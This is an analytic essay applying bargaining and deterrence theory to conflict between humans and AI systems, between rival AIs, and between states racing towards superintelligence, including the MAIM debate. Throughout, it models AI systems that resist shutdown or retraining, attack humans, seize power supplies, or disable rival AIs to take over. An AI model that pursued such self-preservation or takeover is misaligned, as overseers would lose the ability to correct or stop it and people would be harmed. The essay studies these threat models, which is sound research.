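The calculations so far leave out the cost of keeping the peace. Slantchev lists this cost as one of four reasons rational actors can end up fighting. The others are asymmetric information, indivisible stakes and time inconsistency, which means that a party will later want to break its promises. Suppose two equal rivals must each spend 0.12 on weapons to keep a truce. An even split is then worth only 0.38 to each, and a war worth 0.4 looks better if it would end the need for weapons. If Yudkowsky was right about how much deterrence would cost in a world without a singleton, the expense would also give the rivals a reason to fight.

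Trade can make up for some of this. A promise not to attack only prevents the losses of war, while trade produces new gains for as long as the peace lasts. If trade is worth 0.1 to each of two equal rivals, and the other losses from war are as in the first example, each will accept any share above 0.3, so the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use trade to argue for peace between humans and AI systems with different goals. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning. An AI company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system that pursues its own aims, and the system has good reason to prevent this. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each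 gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace.

Humans and AIs cannot secure peace simply by signing a contract not to destroy each other. If one side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it, and the other side might not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be deleted would do much for peace. Humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from such a right, so the AIs would suspect that humans meant to withdraw it later.

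But ordinary courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make many more such exchanges. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 they could have had by attacking. This gives each side a selfish reason to leave the other alone.

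They leave out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would in general only mean that more exchanges were needed. But more exchanges aren't always enough. If a party counts each exchange for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. The total can reach 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, that allows a party to discount the future by up to about 20% a year, which seems achievable. With one exchange a week, the limit is about 3% a year. The discount also has to cover the chance that the other side will attack or stop trading, so trade keeps the peace best between parties who already expect peace to last.

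Adding trade to the game makes peace stable if both sides expect it, but war is stable too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Peace also requires that there be no known final exchange. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would do better to attack than to complete it. Expecting that, each would attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

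Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. Peace might be the cause of trade here, since people trade more readily with neighbours they aren't fighting. In a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. That is good evidence about human voters, but it is less clear whether it applies to powers that could gain everything by a successful attack.

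### When one side has nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept the objection that trade protects only those who have something to offer. If humans had nothing that AIs wanted to buy, the AIs' best strategy would again be to take what humans own. Humans could sell their land and other resources only until the AIs had bought what they wanted, so in the long run human work would have to be worth paying for.

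AIs might gain from trading with humans even if they were better than humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes a full hour. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot could not be searching for primes.

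This depends on what the AI is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips can employ them without giving any up. But humans do need energy, and an AI short of energy would get more out of each unit by doing the work itself. Salib and Goldstein grant that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. A critic of their proposal added that comparative advantage is a theory about workers whose numbers grow slowly, whereas AIs could produce a new worker whenever that took fewer resources than keeping a human alive.

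Even where comparative advantage holds, it does not show that rivals gain more from trade than from force, which is the comparison that matters for peace. It shows that the lawyer gains by hiring the accountant, but not that she gains more than she would by robbing him.

Fearon's model can make that comparison if A's gain from trade, *t*, is added to the value of peace. A then has no reason to attack as long as B's share is smaller than

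(1 − *p*) + *a* + *t*,

which is B's chance of winning a war, plus what the war would cost A, plus what A gains from trading with B. Between the equal rivals above, this comes to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. B can safely hold up to 70% of the prize, and most of its safety comes from its own strength. Now suppose that B has only a 1% chance of winning, that fighting would cost A 0.01, and that trade is worth 0.05 to A. B can safely hold 7%. If A stops needing what B sells, the figure falls to 2%.

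Two evenly matched AIs could therefore stay at peace without trading at all. Humans, as outsiders to their truce, might depend heavily on trade. Salib and Goldstein mention that humans could reduce this dependence by building a system that would destroy resources the AIs value if the AIs ever took over. They compare it to Russia's Dead Hand, which could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders had died. Such a system would protect people by raising *a*, even if they had nothing left to sell, but only if the AIs believed it would work and could not disable it first.

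## What makes a truce between equals break down?

Two equally matched rivals can end up fighting even when there are many deals both prefer to war. Fearon gave two main reasons. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or the rivals may face a commitment problem because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems, since a lottery would settle them if something held the loser to the result.

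### Bluffing about strength

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. B has to make A an offer without knowing how strong A is. B thinks A is equally likely to have a 50% or an 80% chance of winning. If A is weak, it would settle for 0.4, but if it is strong, it would fight rather than accept less than 0.64.

If B offers 0.64, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.36. If it offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is weak, but a strong A will fight, which leaves B with 0.16 on average. Because A is equally likely to be weak or strong, the lower offer gives B 0.38 on average, so a rational B makes that offer and accepts an even chance of war.

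If A is strong, it cannot prevent this by saying so, because a weak A would say the same to get the extra 0.24. Fearon concluded that rivals with such reasons to mislead each other may be unable to clear up their doubts without a real risk of war.

On this account, whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly luck. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, B makes the same offer either way, and the outcome depends on which A it happens to face.

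However, private information seems a poor explanation for long wars. Powell noted in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that about a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and a tenth last more than 25. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do and how determined it is.

Learning about a rival can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain and France made increasingly large concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. As Britain became surer of his aims, it became less willing to satisfy them. Powell thought that models based only on private information could not explain this, because in those models a fully informed side always prefers to satisfy its rival, however much it must concede. He admitted that his own emphasis on commitment problems was a research bet that no theorem supported.

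### When one side expects to grow weaker

Powell was mainly concerned with rivals who know each other's strength perfectly and fight because that strength is about to change. Suppose A and B dispute a resource that yields 1 each period. Both value each period's yield at 0.9 of the previous period's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war would cost each side 1, and the winner would take everything from then on. A has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but B is growing faster, so A's chance will fall to 0.2 next period and stay there.

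War now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole yield of 1 this period. Next period, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to A, so B will have no reason to concede more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to A, so A attacks. War is also worth 4 to B, although a permanent even split would have given each side 5.

B, the rising state, would promise A half of everything forever if that prevented the war. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this promise will be worthless once B is dominant. Even if B is sincere today, A has to worry about what B will want when it is stronger.

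The table shows how much depends on the size of the fall.

| A's chance of winning next period | Value of war to A next period | Most that peace is worth to A now | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 4.60 | Keeps the truce |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 4.15 | Keeps the truce |
| 0.40 | 3 | 3.70 | Attacks |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.90 | Attacks |

If B will later take all it can get, the truce breaks down when A's chance of winning falls below about 0.43. If A could rely on B to leave it everything that B could not win by fighting, the truce would survive a fall to about 0.23. It would still break down at 0.2, because B's war would then be worth 7, so A could expect at most 3 later on, and peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, which is less than 4.

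Powell's general condition is that war is certain when one side's power, measured by what it could get by fighting, rises in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total value of the resource minus what the two sides could expect from fighting, which here is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Fighting is worth 4 to B now and 7 next period, or 6.3 after discounting, a rise of 2.3, which is more than the surplus.

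The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in five steps of 0.06. B can now keep the peace by giving A 94% of the yield in the first period, then 88%, 82%, 76% and 70%, and 10% in every period after that. At each point, A does as well as it would by fighting. Even so, B gets 6 of the 10 overall, compared with 4 from war.

Such a bargain is more difficult in hard times, since B can only pay A out of the current yield. If A's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.45 and the current yield drops from 1 to 0.6, war is worth 3.8 to A and peace at most 3.75, so A attacks. B could prevent the attack by borrowing from a third party to pay A more now.

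The damage that a war would do also affects how large a shift a truce can survive. Powell considered rivals who care about the future almost as much as the present, in a war that destroys a share *d* of the prize. A sudden drop of Δ in one side's chance of winning leads to war if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the drop must exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no drop is large enough. A stalemate is therefore more stable between powers that could ruin each other, unless the new technology also protects its owner from the damage. A power about to become invulnerable threatens both its rival's chance of winning and its rival's ability to retaliate.

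### Concessions, allies and politics at home

A concession can shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Fearon found that rational rivals need not fight over such concessions as long as power changes smoothly with each one, even though each leads to a demand for more. The rising side asks for a little at a time and always leaves its rival as well off as if it had fought.

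War becomes possible when gaining one more small piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make a state stronger. In Powell's version of the model, the jump in strength must be large. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, losing the pass would have to cut a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for war to be possible.

Leaders may also fight because of a shift in power at home. Powell imagined a state in which whichever faction rules must leave the other a minimum share of what the state has. Suppose this share is a fifth, and the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in office if it makes peace but is sure to stay if it wins a war. If the state has an even chance of victory and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the faction can expect 0.32 of the original prize from war. It would need a settlement giving its state 0.64 to do as well,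 but the rival would concede at most 0.6. So the faction goes to war, although its country would do better to settle. Companies and governments that control AI systems have factions too, and the people who decide whether to keep a truce may have more to lose from it than those they represent.

A state may find it too expensive to hold its position. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower considered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. He thought the country could deter a Soviet attack, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

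It is hard to establish how often shifting power causes wars. Powell conceded that, under the theory, only very large shifts seem to lead to war, and that a declining side can usually offset some of its loss by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence he cited comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power soon are more likely to limit what their successors can do. He thought this evidence had limited relevance to places with weak institutions, where losing a few seats does not suddenly transfer power.

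Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin examined 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139, and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of a war. Powell took this as a sign that a third party can shift the balance abruptly by changing sides. Most existing models have only two players, but a multipolar world may have many. Three equal powers might each be safe from either of the others alone, but if two formed an alliance, the third would suddenly be much weaker than its opponents.

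The theory also explains the start of wars better than their end. If A attacks to stop B's rise and both survive, B can begin growing again, and A will have the same reason to attack.

### The advantage of striking first

A truce between equals can also break down if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that each rival would win 65% of the time by attacking and 35% of the time if attacked, and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to each side, so each would rather attack than accept half. No other split would satisfy both, because together they would need 1.04 times the prize. If the attacker won only 60% of the time, attacking would be worth 0.48 and an even split could last. With a fifth of the prize destroyed, the truce fails once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%.

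Powell showed that a first-strike advantage is another form of shifting power. If striking first gives a side a 65% chance of winning, a side that bargains instead of attacking lets its rival strike first, and its own chance drops to 35%. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Neither side has to be growing, so two rivals could be in constant danger even if they remained exactly equal for centuries.

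A power may also strike first because it believes that a rival is about to win, even if the rival could not. Hanson warns that AI projects that announce a plan to take over could provoke this kind of attack.

### Threats and hasty commitments

Even when neither side is growing and neither gains by striking first, the two still have to choose one division from the bargaining range. Each can gain by making itself unable to accept less than it wants. Suppose two equal rivals are dividing something worth 1, and war is worth 0.4 to each. If B binds itself to fight unless it gets 0.59, and A finds out in time, A does best to accept the remaining 0.41. But A could do the same to B, so each wants to commit first. Writers on AI call this a commitment race, but the problem is older. Slantchev covers strategic pre-commitment in his notes alongside preventive war.

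If each side commits to demanding 0.59 of the prize before it learns of the other's commitment, the demands add up to more than the whole prize and they fight. Larger demands make war more likely. Suppose each side secretly chooses whether to commit or stay flexible. Two flexible rivals split the prize evenly, and a flexible rival gives way to a committed one. If both commit with the same probability, and neither could do better by changing it, then with a demand of 0.59 each commits 90% of the time and 81% of disputes end in war. With a demand of 0.55, each commits half the time and 25% end in war.

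Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help keep a truce. An AI that can predict its rival's commitments will give way to them, so its rival has a reason to commit early. The AI may then do better by not trying to predict them. Both have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other, which is when their demands are most likely to clash.

A rival could protect itself with a rule of often refusing greedy demands. In the example, A loses only 0.01 by fighting instead of accepting B's offer of 0.41. If A refuses 48% of the time, B gains nothing by demanding 0.59 instead of splitting evenly. The rule works only if B knows about it before making its demand, so A would still have to commit first.

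### Would AIs be especially likely to fight?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies bargaining theory to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger AIs because bargaining theory explains little about such unequal conflicts. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war, because the usual causes of peace between human rivals may be missing.

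A truce can break down if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. No one knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Humans and AIs have never fought a war to learn from, and weapons that work on people, such as germs and gas, may not affect machines. AIs also often behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which their developers tested them. Goldstein expected many humans to be overconfident, since people who think of AIs as docile tools may not see that they need to bargain with them.

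Some of these difficulties would be smaller between two AIs. If they had similar designs and ran on similar hardware, each could learn a lot about its rival by studying itself. Neither would be likely to dismiss the other as a tool. But two AIs would have no past wars to learn from, and an AI that surprises its own developers may also surprise its rivals.

Goldstein gave three reasons to expect large shifts in power: AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they may gain some abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. However, a test that gives credit only for perfect answers can show a sudden gain when the underlying skill has improved gradually. But the chance of winning is what matters for war, and it might jump even when skill doesn't, for example when an AI becomes just good enough to break into its rival's systems.

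Fast growth threatens a truce only if it changes the rivals' relative strength. Humans have reason to fear AIs that improve every month because humans do not improve at that rate, but two equal AIs that both double their abilities every month remain equal. The danger between them is uneven growth, which self-improvement could cause by turning a small lead into a large one. States face a similar problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes of war, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of conflict as one state approaches superintelligence.

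A bargain to prevent shifts in power could be hard to reach. Goldstein pointed out that humans and AIs might disagree over whether AIs may improve themselves, or whether humans may keep an off-switch. He saw no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AIs. But Fearon's result about gradual concessions suggests that if the AIs' strength rises smoothly, the two sides may be able to bargain over each small step. An off-switch seems harder to compromise on, since it either works or it doesn't.

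Goldstein also worried that a small war might grow into a total one. Human enemies often limit their wars by keeping to obvious lines, such as a coast or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points, which are solutions that each side expects the other to recognise without discussion. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

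Limits on fighting that both sides understand in the same way, such as sparing cities, could keep a minor breach from ending a truce. Humans and AIs may have few such limits. AIs may have no civilians or cities to spare in return for ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Two similar AIs would have more in common, and each could offer to spare whatever the other spared.

Goldstein proposed measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggested making AIs more like humans in some respects, or giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on its borders. Limiting growth seems the most important of these for a truce between equals, because fast growth can cause war even when abilities are measured well.

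### Might one AI win before a truce can form?

A truce between AIs requires that more than one of them survive long enough to make it. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked whether the first powerful AI would disable the others before they could defend themselves. In their simplest model, the leading AI prepares an attack as soon as it is able to. A second AI reaches the same stage later and prepares a defence. Only the leader survives if

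attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare its attack, and its rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The rival's defence is ready after 18 days, before the leader can attack, so both survive. Allowing for some uncertainty about these figures, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single survivor at about 0.3%. If the rival is 60 days behind and the leader needs only 6 days to prepare its attack, a single survivor is almost certain.

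There is a tentative case that attacks will be quicker than defences, and will take less time than the gap between one AI and the next. Research on computer security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. If a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of finding the same flaw as the attacker. A defender that spends enough to find and repair nearly all the flaws can reverse this advantage. The offence–defence balance (the cost of attacking successfully compared with defending) may therefore shift towards defence as AIs invest more.

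In a later version of the model, the AIs decide whether to attack based on what they expect to gain. If an AI values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above one in six. If it values a failed attack at 0, it attacks only when its chance is above one in two. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concluded that a leading AI would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

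Several AIs are more likely to survive when none knows whether it is the leader, because an AI that prepares an attack may be attacked before it is ready. A larger number of AIs also helps, because an AI with an independent 90% chance of disabling each rival has about a 59% chance of disabling all five if it has five rivals, and a 35% chance of disabling all ten if it has ten.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic model, all the AIs take the same time to become powerful, and the speed of that process makes no difference. A successful attack disables its target permanently, while a completed defence stops all future attacks. The defence assumption nearly guarantees a lasting peace between the survivors, because it rules out new weapons that could defeat a completed defence.

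Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assumed that the AIs would not bargain. They argued that a leader could not be trusted to keep a deal because it would still gain by attacking after receiving concessions. They acknowledged that large gains from trade might change this. The assumption also reverses the usual advice about information. If rivals can make deals, uncertainty about strength is dangerous because it leads them to offer too little. If they can't, uncertainty may keep the peace by making each afraid to attack. Keeping AIs ignorant of each other's abilities is therefore good advice only if they can't realistically reach an agreement.

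### Could AIs prove their strength to each other?

Private information might be less of a problem for AIs than for governments, because two AIs could show each other their software or simulate a war and divide the prize according to the result. One participant in an online discussion expected that if several superintelligent AIs appeared at the same time, they would soon agree on something like a values handshake.

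In the bluffing example, if A could prove its 80% chance of winning, it would do so and receive 0.64 without a fight. If A offered no proof, B would conclude that A was weak and offer 0.4, which a weak A would accept. The same reasoning works with many levels of strength. The strongest AI has a reason to prove its strength, and then so does the next strongest, because its rival would otherwise mistake it for a weaker one.

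But sometimes proving an advantage destroys it. A may have an 80% chance of winning only because it has found a flaw in B's defences. If A reveals the flaw, B will repair it, A's chance will fall to 50%, and B will offer only 0.4. A does better to keep the flaw secret and fight, which is worth 0.64. A neutral machine could check A's claim and report only the odds to B, but B would then know it had a flaw and start looking for it.

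An AI might also be unable to prove that it has nothing to hide. It can hand over a program, but its rival may have no way to tell whether that program controls its weapons or whether the AI keeps others elsewhere. If honest AIs sometimes fail to prove their strength, the rival can no longer infer weakness from silence and must again guess how strong the AI is.

Openness can also make threats more effective. An AI that can rewrite itself could make itself willing to fight if offered less than a 0.59 share, then let its rival inspect the result and confirm that the threat is real. If two AIs both did this before inspecting each other, they would go to war despite understanding each other perfectly, because they could not both get 0.59.

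Shifting power can cause a war even when both sides have perfect information. A and B both knew that A's chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and A attacked for that reason. Better forecasts could even cause such a war by alerting A to a change it would otherwise have missed. But an early enough warning would also give the rivals time to agree that B should grow more slowly, so that A's chance fell by 6 percentage points a period instead of 30 at once. B would gain from this agreement because it could expect 6 of the 10 instead of 4. A would accept it only if it could check that B was keeping to the limit and could still respond in time if B broke it.

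## Can a truce hold with no authority above the rivals?

When A and B agree that B will grow more slowly, their agreement has to be self-enforcing. It may hold because the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other, because an attacker would suffer retaliation, or because the available weapons favour the defender.

### Repeated dealing

Suppose two rivals choose each year whether to keep a truce or cheat. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, they are openly hostile and each gets 1. In any single year this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

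Now suppose the game continues with no known last year, and each rival keeps the truce until the other cheats, then stays hostile for ever. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Keeping the truce is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the truce is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

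which means that δ must be at least 0.5. A rival that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's easily meets this condition. But δ also has to include the chance that the game continues. If the same rival sees only an even chance of that, its δ is 0.45 and it cheats.

Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If a cheat can collect 5 a year for *k* years before anyone notices, the truce holds only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. With a ten-year delay, δ must be at least 0.93.

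Permanent hostility is also a dangerous punishment when rivals make mistakes. If there is a 1% chance each year that one of them wrongly believes the other has cheated, the truce will last a hundred years on average. A milder rule is to be hostile for two years and then return to the truce. A rival that cheats gains 2 this year and loses 2 in each year of hostility, so the milder rule deters cheating if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. The same false alarms would then cause roughly two years of hostility a century instead of ending the truce permanently.

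The general result is called the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, that no player can gain by abandoning alone. If a game repeats without a known end and the players are patient enough, then under fairly mild conditions almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more, on average, than it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In this game a player can always secure 1, so a lasting truce worth 3 to each can be an equilibrium.

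The theorem shows that lasting peace without a ruler is possible, but not that it is likely. Permanent hostility is also an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for A to raid B every second year and for B to tolerate it, because A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, which is still better for B than hostility. The outcome depends on what the rivals expect of each other, and the theorem does not explain how those expectations form.

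The economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources under their own rules. In one online discussion, a participant explained her findings by the folk theorem but doubted that they would carry over to advanced AI, which would give the players less reason to deal with each other. That worry is reasonable, because repeated dealing can sustain a truce indefinitely only if the rivals stay patient, keep detecting breaches quickly, and survive a breach to punish it.

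### When one blow could end the game

Suppose A and B each hold half the world, and A can launch an attack that wins everything with probability *q* and otherwise ruins A. The truce holds only while *q* is below 0.5, as with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's AI that lost everything if its attack failed. Greater patience (a higher δ) doesn't change this threshold, because it raises the value of keeping the whole world for ever and the value of keeping half of it for ever by the same proportion.

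Even a *q* below 0.5 may not be low enough if the rivals distrust each other. Suppose *q* is 0.4 for both, and a failed attack leaves the defender with its own half. If A is sure that B will attack tomorrow, waiting gives A a 60% chance of keeping half the world, which is worth 0.3, while attacking today is worth 0.4. If A expects an attack, it does better to wait only when *q* is below a third.

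Between a third and a half, each rival does best to hold back if the other does, and to attack if the other will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause, and it describes a similar disagreement about AI. Some researchers treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while others call it a trust dilemma because racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI more likely. If the second group is right, two states could agree to pause out of self-interest, but each would need good evidence that the other had paused.

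*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more general rule for nuclear first strikes. Let π be the chance that a strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* the damage if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. The strike pays only if success is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, success must be worth more than 102 when π is 0.5, more than 910 when π is 0.1, and more than 10,000 when π is 0.01. In the example of the divided world, A would gain half the world if its attack succeeded and lose half if it failed, and the attack itself would cost nothing.

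### Weapons that survive the first strike

Nuclear powers keep *q* low with second-strike forces, weapons that can survive an attack and still devastate the attacker. Submarines at sea are useful for this because they are hard for an enemy to find. LawAI, a research institute, notes that according to deterrence theory, such forces deter even a country with an overwhelming advantage in conventional weapons.

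Having more weapons also helps. The table assumes that one surviving weapon is enough to ruin the attacker, and that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker therefore needs extraordinary reliability to disarm a large force. But this assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently of the others. If all the weapons depend on one command network, a thousand of them may be no safer than one, because an attacker that can disable the network doesn't have to find the weapons.

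The threat of retaliation also has to be credible. Once A has destroyed most of what B had, B may gain nothing by destroying A, and A may count on B's restraint. One participant in an online discussion thought AIs could make such threats credible more easily than people can, because an AI could make a trillion copies of itself, each built to retaliate at any cost, so that no attacker could expect to escape. This would strengthen deterrence, but the same ability to bind oneself makes commitment races more dangerous.

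Deterrence can keep a truce indefinitely only if each rival can still badly hurt any attacker after absorbing the worst attack anyone can devise. New weapons must never take away that ability, even briefly, and the risk of accidental war must keep falling.

### Does an attacker have to fear destruction?

Two AIs might be unable to threaten each other with destruction, since each could send copies of itself into space before a war. People who discussed this online disagreed about whether the threat of severe damage would be enough to keep the peace.

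One participant argued that an AI would choose peace if war gave it a 70% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 99% of everything it wanted, while peace guaranteed it 60%. But on these figures, the expected value of war is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 70%, which is more than the 60% from peace, so the AI would fight.

The argument works if war would also damage the winner. If the winner would lose more than about 15% of what it wanted, war would be worth less than 60% and the AI would prefer peace. So the threatened damage has to reach the winner as well as the loser, but it can fall far short of destruction.

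A critic in the same discussion doubted that two AIs on Earth could do each other enough damage to deter a war. A government cares about its citizens and cities and has to worry about other countries attacking it when it is weak, but an AI might care about nothing on Earth for its own sake. Its losses in a war here would be tiny compared with the rest of the universe, which the winner could go on to claim. The critic thought a truce was more plausible between two mature superintelligences that met in space after each had taken a large region.

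The critic also expected the AIs to know who would win a war, so the stronger would attack. The first participant replied that no computer can consider every strategy even in the board game Go, and war is far more complicated. A war could also damage the winner's reputation. If the loser sent out a few fast probes with news of the attack, any other powerful AIs the winner later met would have a reason to distrust it. How much this matters depends on whether there are any such AIs to meet.

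### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Those AIs would already exist, whereas two states racing to build the first superintelligence face a different problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this race has no equivalent of the second strike. A state that holds back doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe if its rival goes ahead anyway. So in the paper's model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either side from racing.

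In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggested a way to restore deterrence. They argued that if a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort before it finished. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

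The proposal needs a red line, a step that rivals agree will provoke a response. Hendrycks has suggested that the line be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He expects this to take months, which would leave time for rivals to notice and interfere.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compared the proposal with seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and its victim can usually see it coming and tell who is responsible. AI progress is gradual and easier to hide, and a cyberattack may be hard to trace. A retaliatory nuclear strike would very probably succeed, but nobody knows whether sabotage could stop an AI project. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. China, for example, might decide that sabotage was too dangerous, because the United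 States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) emphasised the difference between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage is mainly denial, and MIRI doubted it would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two series of exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but development slowed rather than stopped. Such games are weak evidence about real states, but they suggest that partial sabotage may become routine.

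Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that critics judged MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM depends on stopping a project beforehand rather than retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They also argued that red lines need not be exact. Nobody knows precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

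This reply answers the objections about retaliation and attribution fairly well, but it is less persuasive on whether denial can deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own programme as by having it attacked, since it loses the programme either way.

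The example of the divided world shows how serious this is. Suppose A starts a project with a 10% chance of escaping sabotage and winning everything. If failure costs A only the project, it keeps its half of the world and has almost nothing to lose by trying. To deter A, failure must cost it more than

*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

of what it already holds. That is a ninth of its holdings when *q* is 10%, and half of them when *q* is a third. Sabotage alone would rarely do so much damage, so MAIM seems to need a threat of wider punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival, since a state that had to protect its projects would have less to spend on research.

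In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimated how likely MAIM is to work in practice. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work. Delaney considered separately whether such a regime could last for years or decades, and thought this would depend crucially on verification.

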